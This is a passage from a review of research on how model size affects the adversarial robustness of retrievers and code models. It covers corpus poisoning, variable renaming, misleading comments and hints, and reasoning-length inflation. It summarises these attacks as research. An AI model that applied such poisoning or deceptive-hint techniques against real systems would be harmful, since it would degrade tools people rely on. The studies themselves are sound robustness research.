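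But the lines for larger models lay higher, so the attacker needed more compute to overcome the same amount of defence compute. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it. That extrapolates from one model family, one defence and a few tasks, and the slopes were worse for the defender when the attack was unfamiliar. Renaming also differs from all the attacks tested here, which leave the original text intact, because it changes existing input tokens that may carry useful information.

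### Embedding models of one family

Unlike classifiers, which choose between labels, many code tools compare embeddings to find functions that do the same job. Text search systems built on embedding models work in the same way, turning queries and documents into embeddings and returning the documents whose embeddings lie closest to the query's. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 embedding models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

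They first altered the queries. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, misspellings cut the quality of the top ten results by 17.4% for the smallest model and 10.1% for the largest. Size also clearly helped when they replaced words with synonyms or reduced a question to keywords. It helped less, and less consistently, when they reordered words or paraphrased the whole question. Of these changes, synonym replacement is the most like renaming a variable, but an attacker can rename `result` to `color` without keeping the word's meaning.

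Li and colleagues also poisoned the collection by adding 50 documents, each with 50 tokens chosen by a gradient search to make it appear in the results for many queries. The attack succeeded on a query if any of these documents reached the top 20. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, the success rate fell from 25.1% for the smallest model to 11.0% for the largest. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded slightly less often against the 4-billion-parameter model than against the 8-billion one. Li and colleagues call the evidence on size preliminary, which seems right for three models from one family.

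Differences between families were much larger. With the same number of poisoned documents on HotpotQA, the attack succeeded on none of the queries against GTE, 43.8% against Linq and 99.5% against Contriever, an older encoder. Much of Contriever's weakness probably comes from its scoring rule, which favours embeddings with large values, so an attacker can raise a document's rank without making it more relevant. Li and colleagues conclude that parameter count is a useful guide to robustness within the Qwen3 family but not across designs.

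They also copied poisoned documents made for one model into the collection of another. The success rate stayed below 1% for every pair, including those in which Contriever was the target. Testing Contriever only with attacks made for other models would have greatly overstated its robustness, as with the deeper transformers that Anwar and colleagues attacked.

Their data also allow a rough check of whether the Lipschitz constant predicts robustness. They approximated the constant by averaging how far each of a model's main weight matrices can stretch its input. Across seven models, this average did not correlate significantly with any measure of robustness. Seven models is a small sample, and averaging over layers is a crude substitute for measuring sensitivity near real inputs. Still, the result does not support ranking these models by smoothness alone.

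How closely a model's embeddings crowd together was a better predictor. Models with more crowded embeddings lost more performance to misspellings, with a correlation of 0.92 on Natural Questions. But when Li and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3 model to spread its embeddings out, its robustness did not consistently improve. A property that correlates with robustness, including size, may not cause it.

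### Pairs of older language models

Many studies compare only two or three sizes, so their results are much more likely to be due to chance. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 to detect hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They trained one version of each model directly on 600 examples of its target task. They trained another version first on 12,000 examples of a different kind of bias. They then attacked both versions with two methods that replace words with synonyms.

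In their text, they report that the success rate after direct training fell with size in BERT and RoBERTa and rose with size in GPT-2. The detailed results that they publish support only part of this. Averaging over the three tasks gives the following figures:

| Model | Parameters | Attack success after direct training | Relative increase after the extra training stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 46.5% | 14% |
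| BERT | 340 million | 49.2% | 3% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 41.5% | 19% |
| RoBERTa | 355 million | 40.6% | 12% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 43.9% | 12% |
| GPT-2 | 345 million | 40.5% | 13% |
| GPT-2 | 762 million | 44.2% | 1% |

The larger BERT was slightly easier to attack than the smaller one, the two RoBERTa models were nearly equal, and GPT-2 had no steady trend. Including the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which averaged 49.5%, would produce a rise with size, but Turbal and colleagues fine-tuned it differently, training only a small set of added parameters. The other differences are a few points at most, and with only 600 training examples, another random sample might have reversed them.

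The last column more strongly supports a different claim, that size may protect a model from some of the side effects of further training, even if it doesn't make the model more robust to begin with. Training on a second dataset first usually made the models easier to attack, and the largest model in each family was harmed least. In RoBERTa, however, the average combines opposite results. The larger model became harder to attack on gender bias and 33.5% easier to attack on political bias.

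### A claim that smaller models are steadier

De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, report the opposite pattern: larger models in a family were more fragile. They gave seven models 19 problems in science, mathematics and economics, each in its original wording and in several reworded versions that rearranged the facts, made the problem longer or shorter, or set it in an exam or a business. They scored each answer by comparing its embedding with that of a reference solution, and counted a pair of answers as stable if their scores differed by less than 0.05.

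Their results include three families with two sizes each:

| Model | Average change in score | Stable answers | Similarity of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.049 | 79.6% | 0.914 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 0.072 | 69.7% | 0.891 |
| Hermes 4, 70 billion | 0.086 | 50.7% | 0.832 |
| Hermes 4, 405 billion | 0.109 | 67.1% | 0.878 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 0.211 | 27.0% | 0.527 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 0.143 | 64.5% | 0.772 |

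Qwen3 is the only family that fits the claim on all three measures, with smaller models steadier than larger ones. The larger gpt-oss model was steadier than the smaller one on all three, by a wide margin. The Hermes result is undecided. The larger model had a bigger average change but more stable answers and more consistent reasoning, and de Zarzà and colleagues found no significant difference between the two models.

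Even the Qwen3 result is weak evidence. The percentages are based on 152 comparisons per model, so the two Qwen3 models differ by 15 answers. The models also chose their words partly at random and answered each version only once, so it's unclear how much of a change came from the rewording and how much from chance. One rewording also adds contrasts with other scenarios, which de Zarzà and colleagues concede may not preserve the meaning.

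Scoring by resemblance is also a problem because an answer can closely resemble the reference solution and still end with the wrong number. Nor does steadiness guarantee good answers, since the smaller Qwen3 model was the steadiest of the seven but had an average score of 0.514, compared with 0.667 for the smaller Hermes model. Repeating each question several times and checking the final answers would test the claim much better.

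### Compressed code models

For code, Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *Model Compression vs. Adversarial Robustness*, compressed three full-size models: CodeBERT, an encoder; CodeGPT, a generative model; and PLBART, which combines an encoder with a generator. They used three tasks in Java: deciding whether two pieces of code do the same job, finding security flaws, and summarising code in English. They then attacked each model with four black-box methods that search for new variable names that make it fail.

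They compared three ways of compressing a model. Pruning sets the parameters closest to zero to exactly zero. Quantisation stores each parameter less precisely, here in 8 bits instead of 32. Distillation trains a smaller model (the student) to imitate the outputs of the original (the teacher). For pruning and quantisation, they chose the most compressed version that lost no more than 5% of accuracy. Within that limit, pruning set 40% to 45% of CodeBERT's weights to zero, depending on the task.

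Compressed models were usually easier to attack than their originals:

| Method | Comparisons | Share in which the compressed model was more robust |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 36 | 12% |
| Quantisation | 36 | 22% |
| Distillation | 8 | 0% |

The 36 comparisons cover three models, three tasks and four attacks. These shares count how often a compressed model did better, regardless of the margin, so a loss of a tenth of a point counts the same as a very large one. The compression methods sometimes differed greatly. When the ALERT attack targeted versions of CodeBERT that detect duplicated code, it succeeded against 97.1% of the distilled model's correct answers, compared with 16.8% for the pruned model and 9.7% for the quantised one. Before the attack, the distilled model was as accurate as the original, at 96%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this weakness.

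The summarisation results are harder to interpret. Awal and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the new summary scored zero on BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences it shares with a reference summary. Some compressed models scored much lower even before the attack. Quantisation cut CodeBERT's score from 18.8 to 14.8, and pruning cut PLBART's from 17.7 to 13.7. A model with a lower starting score may fall to zero more easily, even if renaming damages its summaries no more than the uncompressed model's. Summarisation accounts for a third of the comparisons for pruning and quantisation.

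Pruning and quantisation experiments also show little about the effect of parameter count, because neither method changes it. A pruned model has as many parameters as before, but many are zero and have no effect. It is not equivalent to a smaller model, though its capacity has arguably shrunk. Awal and colleagues pruned after fine-tuning and did not train the remaining parameters further to compensate for those set to zero. A quantised model keeps all its parameters but stores them at lower precision. This makes the file smaller, which can cause confusion when people give model size in megabytes.

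### Quantisation in larger code generators

A second study of quantisation reached a different result. *Smaller = Weaker?* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared original and quantised versions of 12 models that write code, with 350 million to 33 billion parameters. The quantised version was more robust in 51.6% of comparisons and the original in 42.9%, which works out at 65 against 54, with seven ties. A split this uneven would occur fairly often by chance even if all the comparisons were independent, and many were not, because they used the same problems with different sets of tests.

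Fang and colleagues report that models with 1 to 3 billion parameters tended to become more robust after quantisation, while models above 7 billion tended to be more robust in their original form. The result for the larger models agrees with that of Awal and colleagues, who had tested much smaller models, but the result for models of 1 to 3 billion parameters contradicts it, so no simple trend with size fits both studies.

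The pattern also varied by model family. On a set of basic Python problems, quantisation made DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter model more robust to every kind of edit, but made Meta's 8-billion-parameter LLaMA consistently less robust. The small difference in size is unlikely to explain these opposite results. Quantisation made DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter model more robust to changes in letter case in the prompt, but less robust to word changes and to paraphrases of the whole prompt.

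The two studies also made different kinds of edits. Awal and colleagues searched for damaging variable names, while Fang and colleagues changed only the English description of the task and left any code in the prompt alone. Fang and colleagues capitalised up to five letters, replaced some words with synonyms at random, or translated the description into German and back. They did not search for the most damaging edits. In one example, the translation changed "given" to "specified", and the original DeepSeek model of 6.7 billion parameters then returned the length of a list instead of counting the lists inside it. The quantised version still solved the problem.

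Their measure slightly favours quantised models too. It divides the original model's absolute drop in accuracy by the quantised model's, and a ratio above 1 counts as a win for quantisation. Absolute drops favour weaker models, though the bias is probably small here, since 8-bit quantisation lowered accuracy on unedited prompts by only 0.36% on average. The ratios can also be unstable. One model scored 5.0 on a set of 164 problems, which could mean the original lost five problems and the quantised version lost one.

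Fang and colleagues also added random noise to the models' parameters, and quantised models generally withstood more of it. This shows that they tolerate damage to their weights, but renaming a variable doesn't change the weights. These results only weakly support Spiess and colleagues' suspicion that GPT-5 Nano withstood renaming because of its coarser numerical format. Coarser formats may help some models in some tests, but in most cases they made CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART easier to attack by renaming.

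### What distillation changes besides size

Of the three methods, only distillation reduces the number of parameters. It won none of its comparisons, but there were only eight, all on CodeBERT, covering two tasks and four attacks. The distillation tool did not support summarisation and was designed only for encoders, so CodeGPT and PLBART were left out of these comparisons. Awal and colleagues conclude that robustness tends to decline as compression makes models smaller. Quantised models keep all their parameters, so the evidence on parameter count comes from the distilled versions of CodeBERT.

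The student differs from its teacher in more than size. The tool first searches for a smaller design that fits within a memory limit, then trains the student to match the scores that CodeBERT gives to unlabelled examples. Before it was fine-tuned, CodeBERT had learned from a large collection of code with a great variety of variable names. A student that learns mainly from its teacher's answers on one task may learn shortcuts that are enough to reproduce those answers, such as relying heavily on names. It could then match the teacher on ordinary code but fail when someone changes the names.

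Two more models would help to separate these explanations. The first would have the student's small architecture but the same pretraining and fine-tuning as CodeBERT. If it were much more robust to renaming than the student, distillation would be the likelier cause of the student's weakness. The second would be a student as large as CodeBERT, trained only to imitate it. If it also failed under nearly every attack, small size could not explain its failure.

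## Robustness benchmarks across sizes of one model family

Makers of code models often release several sizes with a similar design and training recipe, so testing a whole family gives a rough idea of how size affects robustness. In most families tested so far, larger models keep a bigger share of their accuracy when the code changes, but the trend is uneven and reverses on at least one task. Different training at the same size often affects robustness as much as a several-fold increase in parameters.

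### CodeGen and InCoder on Python

ReCode (Wang and colleagues, 2022) was the first broad comparison. It tested CodeGen with 2, 6 and 16 billion parameters and InCoder with 1 and 6 billion. The models wrote or completed short Python functions from two problem sets, HumanEval and MBPP. ReCode applied four groups of edits to the prompts: changes to the English description, the function's name, the syntax of partly written code, and the layout of that code. A model got credit for a problem only if it solved all five random versions of every edit in the group.

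Wang and colleagues report that, by this worst-case standard, the average accuracy of CodeGen's Python-specialised version rose from 0.174 at 2 billion parameters to 0.217 at 16 billion. But a second measure, Robust Relative, worsened from 27.90% to 35.91%. It is the share of answers that flip, which happens when at least one edited version of a solved problem fails or at least one edited version of an unsolved problem succeeds.

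Both numbers can rise because they count different problems. The published rates for edits to the descriptions of HumanEval's 164 problems correspond to these counts:

| | CodeGen, 2 billion | CodeGen, 16 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with the original description | 38 | 50 |
| Solved with every edited description | 20 | 21 |
| Lost | 18 | 29 |
| Gained | 16 | 29 |
| Robust Relative | 34 of 164, or 20.7% | 58 of 164, or 35.4% |

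The split between lost and gained problems assumes that neither model solved all fifty edited versions of a problem whose original version it had failed. The larger model had more solved problems to lose. It also had more near misses, and the edited descriptions gave it fifty chances to solve each one. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may overfit. Half of the larger model's changes here were improvements, but overfitting is still possible because the relative drop in this group also grew, from 47% to 58%.

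Across all the groups, the relative drop hardly differs between the smallest and largest models:

| CodeGen, Python version | Accuracy on originals | Worst-case accuracy | Relative drop | Robust Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 35.0% | 17.0% | 50.0% | 29.3% |
| 6 billion | 41.9% | 17.4% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| 16 billion | 45.8% | 21.7% | 51.1% | 36.4% |

InCoder improved with size, from a relative drop of 70.2% at 1 billion parameters to 63.6% at 6 billion. The multilingual version of CodeGen improved only a little, from 61.9% at 2 billion to 58.8% at 16 billion. These figures are plain averages of the detailed results for four groups of edits and two problem sets, and they differ slightly from the averages Wang and colleagues quote.

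Training data made a bigger difference than size. The Python version of CodeGen with 2 billion parameters had a worst-case accuracy of 17.0%, compared with 11.9% for the multilingual version with 16 billion, and a smaller relative drop. All the tests were in Python, which gave the specialised model an advantage.

The scoring is also so strict that it sometimes hides differences between models. Under syntax edits on MBPP, every model lost between 93% and 98% of its accuracy, which leaves little room to compare models by size.

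### The same edits in other languages

Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, adapted ReCode's edits to Java, C++ and JavaScript. They also checked each answer with more than 700 test cases on average, where the earlier multilingual benchmark had about seven. Averaging their worst-case results over three languages and four groups of edits gives these relative drops:

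| Model | Parameters | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| InCoder | 1 billion | 59.3% |
| InCoder | 6 billion | 50.8% |
| CodeGen, multilingual | 2 billion | 47.3% |
| CodeGen, multilingual | 6 billion | 50.5% |
| Magicoder | 7 billion | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 billion | 32.1% |

The larger InCoder model was more robust than the smaller one in 8 of the 12 combinations of language and edit group, and the two tied in one. The larger CodeGen model was more robust in only 5 of 12, and in Java it was less robust than the smaller one under all four groups of edits. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that a larger model is not reliably more robust.

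These older models solved so few problems that the comparison is unreliable. Without any edits, the smaller InCoder solved about 2% of the Java problems from the description alone, or three or four out of 164. The gap between generations is more reliable. Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder are only slightly larger than the 6-billion-parameter CodeGen, yet they solved several times as many problems from descriptions and lost a much smaller share of them after edits. Rabbi and colleagues attribute Magicoder's robustness to its training on instructions built from varied open-source code, but they did not test this.

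### CodeCrash: following what a program does

Writing a function from a description requires little understanding of existing code. *CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests that understanding more directly. In output prediction, the model receives a function and an input and must state what the function returns. In input prediction, it receives the function and a return value and must find an input that produces that value.

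The benchmark has 1,279 questions. Of these, 800 use short functions that a language model wrote, all named `f`. The other 479 use 85 solutions that people submitted to LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and these have meaningful names. Input prediction uses only the functions written by the language model.

Three of the edits change the structure of the code:

- Renaming replaces every function, parameter and variable name with a placeholder such as `Var_1`.
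- Rewritten conditions turn a test such as `x > 0` into a roundabout equivalent such as `(lambda: x > 0)()`.
- Useless code adds branches that never run, global variables that reuse local names, and functions that would loop forever if anything called them.

Lam and colleagues also apply all three edits at once. Three further edits insert false text: comments that misdescribe the code, `print` statements with similar messages, and plausible but wrong hints about the result. None of these changes what the function returns. The two kinds of edit deserve separate treatment because relying on a false comment is a different mistake from losing track of a renamed variable.

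The 17 main models date mostly from 2024. When they answered output questions directly, without working through the steps, renaming lowered their scores by an average of 4.6 percentage points, rewriting conditions by 1.6 and adding useless code by 6.5. All three changes together lowered scores by 14.0 points, more than the sum of their separate effects. Renaming lowered scores much more on the LeetCode solutions (8.2 points) than on the functions already called `f` (2.4 points), so the models had evidently relied on informative function names.

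Lam and colleagues compare sizes using a weighted average of the relative drops. The combined structural edits get half the weight, the hints a quarter, and the comments and `print` statements an eighth each. In the table below, the figures for renaming and useless code combine the published drops on the two sets of questions.

| Model | Renaming | Useless code | All structural edits | False hints | Weighted average |
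|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1, 8 billion | 4.4% | 10.5% | 22.2% | 25.1% | 23.0% |
| LLaMA 3.1, 70 billion | 3.9% | 8.2% | 18.7% | 17.3% | 20.4% |
| LLaMA 3.1, 405 billion | 8.2% | 8.0% | 18.6% | 13.9% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 10.8% | 22.3% | 35.3% | 37.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 10.0% | 17.1% | 36.1% | 14.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 8.5% | 6.9% | 25.4% | 19.7% | 23.6% |
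| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 6.6% | 12.8% | 24.0% | 25.2% | 23.3% |

The weighted average fell with size in both families, though Qwen2.5 barely improved beyond 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o also lost less than GPT-4o-mini (18.4% against 28.2%), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost less than Claude 3.5 Haiku (19.6% against 26.5%). But Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro lost more than the lower-tier Gemini 1.5 Flash (21.8% against 18.1%). These three companies don't publish parameter counts, so these comparisons are between product tiers, not known sizes.

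Results for single edits follow the trend less closely. Renaming hurt the 405-billion-parameter LLaMA about twice as much as the 70-billion-parameter one. Both models lost almost the same share under the combined structural edits, so the larger model's better average comes entirely from its resistance to false text. For instance, false comments caused a 9.6% drop in the larger model, compared with 22.5% in the 70-billion-parameter one. For renaming and useless code alone, there is some evidence that size helps in Qwen2.5, but none in LLaMA beyond 70 billion parameters.

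The choice of measure also affects the conclusion here. The combined structural edits lowered the scores of the three LLaMA models by 7.9, 9.8 and 11.0 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. Someone who looked only at these absolute drops would conclude that larger LLaMA models are more fragile.

### A reversal on input prediction

On input prediction, false hints hurt the larger Qwen2.5 models more. The pattern appears when the models answer directly and disappears when they first work through the code step by step:

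| Qwen2.5 | False hints, direct answer | False hints, step by step | All structural edits, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 9.3% | 14.4% | 44.4% |
| 14 billion | 8.7% | 1.2% | 38.4% |
| 32 billion | 20.6% | 11.0% | 26.1% |
| 72 billion | 25.5% | 6.9% | 26.9% |

The absolute drops also grow with size, from 3.6 points to 16.5, so the reversal does not result from measuring drops in relative terms. Even so, the largest model answered about 48% of the questions correctly when the hints were present, compared with 35% for the smallest.

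One possible explanation is that a larger model understands a hint well enough to act on it, while a smaller one gets less out of any text in the program, true or false. Lam and colleagues did not test this, but they describe a related effect in which false comments slightly raised the average score on input prediction. Many inputs can produce the same output, so a comment that discourages a model from analysing part of the code can lead it to a simple answer that happens to work.

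The reversal may be specific to Qwen2.5. Among the LLaMA models, hints hurt the middle size most, with relative drops of 7.2%, 17.4% and 7.8%. Structural edits did not produce the reversal even in Qwen2.5, where the two larger models had much smaller drops than the two smaller ones. The results are good evidence that hints can mislead a larger model more, but not that renaming or dead code affects it more.

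### What reasoning changes

Lam and colleagues also asked the 17 models to work through each program before answering. This reduced the average weighted drop on output prediction from 23.2% to 13.7%. The drop shrank most for false hints, from 19.7% to 6.2%. For `print` statements containing false messages, it shrank only from 23.6% to 19.6%, because models that trace a program line by line also trace these messages and often use them in their reasoning.

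With step-by-step answers, the largest models in both families remained the most robust, but Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters was less robust than the version with 7 billion. From smallest to largest, the weighted drops were 20.0%, 19.2% and 11.8% for LLaMA and 19.5%, 27.3%, 16.2% and 10.6% for Qwen2.5. Answering step by step made the smallest LLaMA more sensitive to the combined structural edits, increasing its relative drop from 22% to 28% on output prediction and from 31% to 62% on input prediction. Lam and colleagues discarded answers longer than 2,000 tokens, which may have lowered the score of a small model that used up the limit on useless code.

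Training a model to reason at length has a much larger effect than asking it to reason step by step. The table shows this with relative drops under the combined structural edits for two pairs of models with equal parameter counts. QwQ is a reasoning model the same size as Qwen2.5 32B, and DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on the same 671-billion-parameter design as DeepSeek-V3.

| Size | Ordinary model, direct answer | Ordinary model, step by step | Reasoning model |
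|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion (Qwen) | 25.4% | 17.4% | 0.7% |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek) | 21.4% | 10.0% | 1.3% |

On this benchmark, reasoning training improved robustness to these edits far more than any increase in size did. A reasoning model with 32 billion parameters was as robust as one about twenty times larger. The reasoning models may have been robust partly because the questions were easy. They answered 93% to 100% of the original questions correctly, so an edit could make a program harder to follow without causing a wrong answer. Longer programs might reveal differences that this test misses.

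This steadiness doesn't extend to every edit. False hints also more than doubled the average length of QwQ's reasoning on the LeetCode questions, from about 1,500 tokens to 3,700. In 4 of the 479 cases, QwQ wrote more than 32,000 tokens, and one of these answers ended with thousands of repetitions of "Hmm". An attacker could therefore make such a model slow and expensive to run without making its answers wrong.

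Misleading hints reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini more when it reasoned for longer. On the LeetCode questions, its accuracy fell by 19.6 points at low effort and 28.4 points at high effort. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ lost about a point each. Longer reasoning gave o3-mini more chances to abandon a correct answer, while the other two models usually checked the hint and rejected it. Since OpenAI has not published o3-mini's size or training in detail, the cause of the difference is unclear.

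A follow-up study, *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), applied the same edits to newer programs from two coding sites. It tested 26 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. Accuracy fell by an average of 14.1%, so the weakness persisted into that generation. The two projects share authors and edits, so this is not an independent confirmation.

Gao and colleagues' average over these models reveals little about the effect of size, because the models differ so much in accuracy on unedited programs. Qwen3 models with 30, 32 and 235 billion parameters answered 92.3%, 94.0% and 94.1% of the questions on program behaviour correctly, while Qwen2.5 with 72 billion answered 48.2%. DeepSeek-R1 answered 95.1% correctly and DeepSeek-V3 answered 57.7%. The models therefore fall into two groups, one with much more accuracy to lose than the other, and the groups differ much more in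 training than in parameter count.

### Models from the end of 2025

*Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and seven open models on output prediction. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 are the most recent models in this group of studies, though newer models have since replaced them. The study used the same two sets of programs as CodeCrash and made one edit at a time: renaming variables, mirroring comparisons, swapping the branches of an `if`, turning `for` loops into `while` loops, or unrolling the last iterations of a loop.

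The paper reports that unrolling loops in the LeetCode programs lowered GPT-5.2's score from 97.1% to 29.0% and Gemini 3's from 100% to 29.6%. It concludes that scaling up models will not fix the problem.

The drop after loop unrolling may instead come from how the benchmark scores programs that the edit doesn't change. All nine models, from LLaMA 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to GPT-5.2, kept between 24% and 33% of their original score, and such different models are unlikely to be equally fragile. If only about 30% of the programs had a loop that the tool could unroll, and the score counted the rest as failures, every model would show a drop of this size even if the edit did no harm. The other structural edits may have the same problem to a lesser degree. Scoring only the programs that each edit changed would settle the question.

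This should affect renaming less, because nearly every program has a variable to rename. Eight of the nine models scored higher after renaming. GPT-5.2 went from 97.1% to 98.5% on the LeetCode programs, and Qwen2.5-Coder from 62.6% to 76.6%. The ninth, Gemini 3, fell from 100% to 68.1%. The increases may have occurred because Orvalho and Kwiatkowska made up to two edited versions of each program and counted the programs that a model got right, so a second version could give the model another chance.

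Spiess and colleagues found the opposite when they renamed variables, with GPT-5.2 losing 23 points and Gemini 3 Pro only one. Their new names came from popular projects and could suggest a false meaning, while Orvalho and Kwiatkowska used meaningless random strings such as `eAJMfVcq`. This difference might explain why GPT-5.2 did better with random strings, but not why Gemini did worse. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also allowed most models up to five attempts, telling them to try again after each wrong answer. Neither study is a sound basis for ranking the two models until someone tests both with both kinds of names under one procedure.

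Their other experiment suggests why some models might be more fragile than others. Programmers judged whether the models' explanations for their correct answers to unedited LeetCode questions were sound. The reasoning was flawed in 55% of correct answers from LLaMA 3.2, 50% from Mistral 7B, 10% from Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.2% from GPT-5.2. A model that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning may be less likely to reach it again when the code looks different. However, Mistral and Qwen2.5-Coder both have about 7 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't determine how sound the reasoning is.

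### Large general models and small specialised ones

Wu, Li and colleagues made a wider comparison, between large language models and small encoders trained for a single task. *SoK*, published in December 2025, reviews security research on AI for code and reports new experiments. These tested six large models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 235B.

In the first experiment, the models had to find vulnerable functions in C and C++. The small model was UniXcoder, an encoder about the size of CodeBERT. Wu and colleagues had trained it on thousands of labelled functions from the same collection, but they gave the large models only an instruction. On unedited code, UniXcoder had an F1 score of about 0.85, far above the large models' 0.61 to 0.66. It was also among the most robust models. Six kinds of edits, including misleading names and code that only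 appears to make a function safe, changed its accuracy by an average of 6.1%, compared with about 19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout.

Only GPT-4o did better, at 4.4%. Its lead is doubtful because it started with low accuracy on one group of functions and improved there after the edit, which offset losses elsewhere. The large models scored just above 0.6 on a balanced set of vulnerable and safe functions, which is not far above guessing, so many of their answers may have been easy to change. The experiment is good evidence that a small model with the right training can withstand these edits, but not that small size helps, because only the small model had been trained for the task.

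In the second experiment, Wu and colleagues tested translation between programming languages, using 200 programs from a benchmark that exchanges loops, rewrites expressions and conditions, and reorders statements, all without changing behaviour. The large models generally lost a smaller share of their accuracy than four fine-tuned models of the older kind, including UniXcoder. The figures for the older models come from earlier papers, so the two groups may not have translated the same programs under the same conditions.

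Even here, the results could depend on details that have little to do with robustness. Qwen3 correctly translated 88% of the unedited Java programs into Python but only 56% of the unedited Python programs into Java, and it lost 38% of that Python-to-Java accuracy after the edits. Much of the trouble was that Qwen3 did not write the Java methods in the form the test software required. Showing it a few examples reduced the problem without changing its size or training.

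Reasoning did not consistently help with translation. Models with built-in reasoning lost more performance than the others under the behaviour-preserving edits, the reverse of the CodeCrash result. They did well on a second benchmark, which scrambles a program's structure or deletes parts of it. However, deleting parts of a program changes what it does, and the benchmark scores translations by their resemblance to a reference text. Its results therefore reflect how well models cope with damaged input more than how well they recognise equivalent programs.

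### Size, data and tuning within a family

Comparing models from one maker removes some of these differences but not all. Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest Qwen2.5 model may have been trained on considerably more text than the larger ones. Makers also tune the trained models to follow instructions, and the same tuning can affect large and small models differently. A steady improvement across a family could therefore come from parameter count, from how training interacts with it, or from both.

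The LLaMA results in CodeCrash give a sense of how much tuning alone might contribute. Meta's later LLaMA 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, like the middle LLaMA 3.1 model, but its weighted drop on output prediction was 16.4%, compared with 20.4% for the older model. That is nearly as good as the 15.8% drop of the 405-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1, which is almost six times as large. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the 32-billion-parameter version with extra training on code dropped 22.1%, slightly less than the general 72-billion-parameter model.

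The models in a family also start from different sets of solved questions. The largest LLaMA 3.1 answered 59% of the original output questions correctly and the smallest 35%. Publishing each model's answer to every question, before and after each edit, would let others compare the two on the questions both answered correctly before the edit. Isolating the effect of parameter count would also require training several sizes of a code model on identical data and tuning them in the same way before running that comparison.

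## When familiar function names change their meaning

The best-known evidence that size can hurt a model's handling of code comes from a test that swaps the meanings of two familiar function names. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) found that in several families of language models, larger models were more confident in the wrong answer. Researchers use the term inverse scaling for cases where performance on a task gets worse as models get larger. The pattern was clear in models trained mainly on ordinary text, but not in models trained on code. Some recent reasoning models pass the same test or a similar one.

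### The identifier swap

Python has built-in functions such as `len`, which returns the length of something, and `print`, which displays it. A program can reassign these names. The first line below gives each name the other's function:

```
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

The function `print_len` must display the length of `x`. After the swap, `print` measures and `len` displays, so the correct body is `len(print(x))`. The usual `print(len(x))` would display `x` itself and then stop with an error, because the value `len` now returns has no length.

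Miceli-Barone and colleagues built 1,000 such problems from functions in 559 public code repositories. Each function had a short description and used at least two built-in functions. The researchers chose two of these built-ins at random and put the line that swaps them at the top. They paired the original body, which the swap had made wrong, with a version that exchanged the two names and was therefore correct.

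In the main experiment, the models didn't write any code. The researchers calculated the probability that each model gave to each body as a continuation of the prompt, and from these a loss:

loss = −ln[ *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + *P*(wrong)) ]

A model with no preference has a loss of 0.69. If the correct body gets 10% of the combined probability, the loss is 2.3, and if it gets 1%, the loss is 4.6.

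### Results by family

Every model preferred the wrong body, so accuracy was zero at every size. The inverse scaling appeared only in the loss, which measures how strongly a model favoured the wrong body. The table gives the correlation between size and loss, both on logarithmic scales, so a positive number means that larger models tended to have higher loss.

| Family | Parameters | Models | Correlation |
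|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (Meta) | 125 million to 13 billion | 6 | 0.94 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 350 million to 175 billion | 4 | 0.97 |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | 350 million to 175 billion | 4 | 0.94 |
| CodeGen, multilingual | 350 million to 16 billion | 4 | 0.46 |
| CodeGen, Python | 350 million to 16 billion | 4 | 0.10 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 12 and 175 billion | 2 | −1.00 |
| FLAN-T5 (Google) | 80 million to 11 billion | 5 | 0.01 |

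The correlation for Codex means very little because it comes from only two points, and any two points with different losses give a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. The other correlations show how consistently the loss rose with size, but not by how much. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use "model size" to mean both parameters and training data, because developers often increase them together. However, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reports training every size on 300 billion tokens, so the result for that family largely isolates the effect of parameter count.

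The three families that showed strong inverse scaling were all general text models. CodeGen, the only code family with more than two sizes, was mostly flat. The study is therefore weak evidence that larger code models are more fragile, although its title suggests otherwise.

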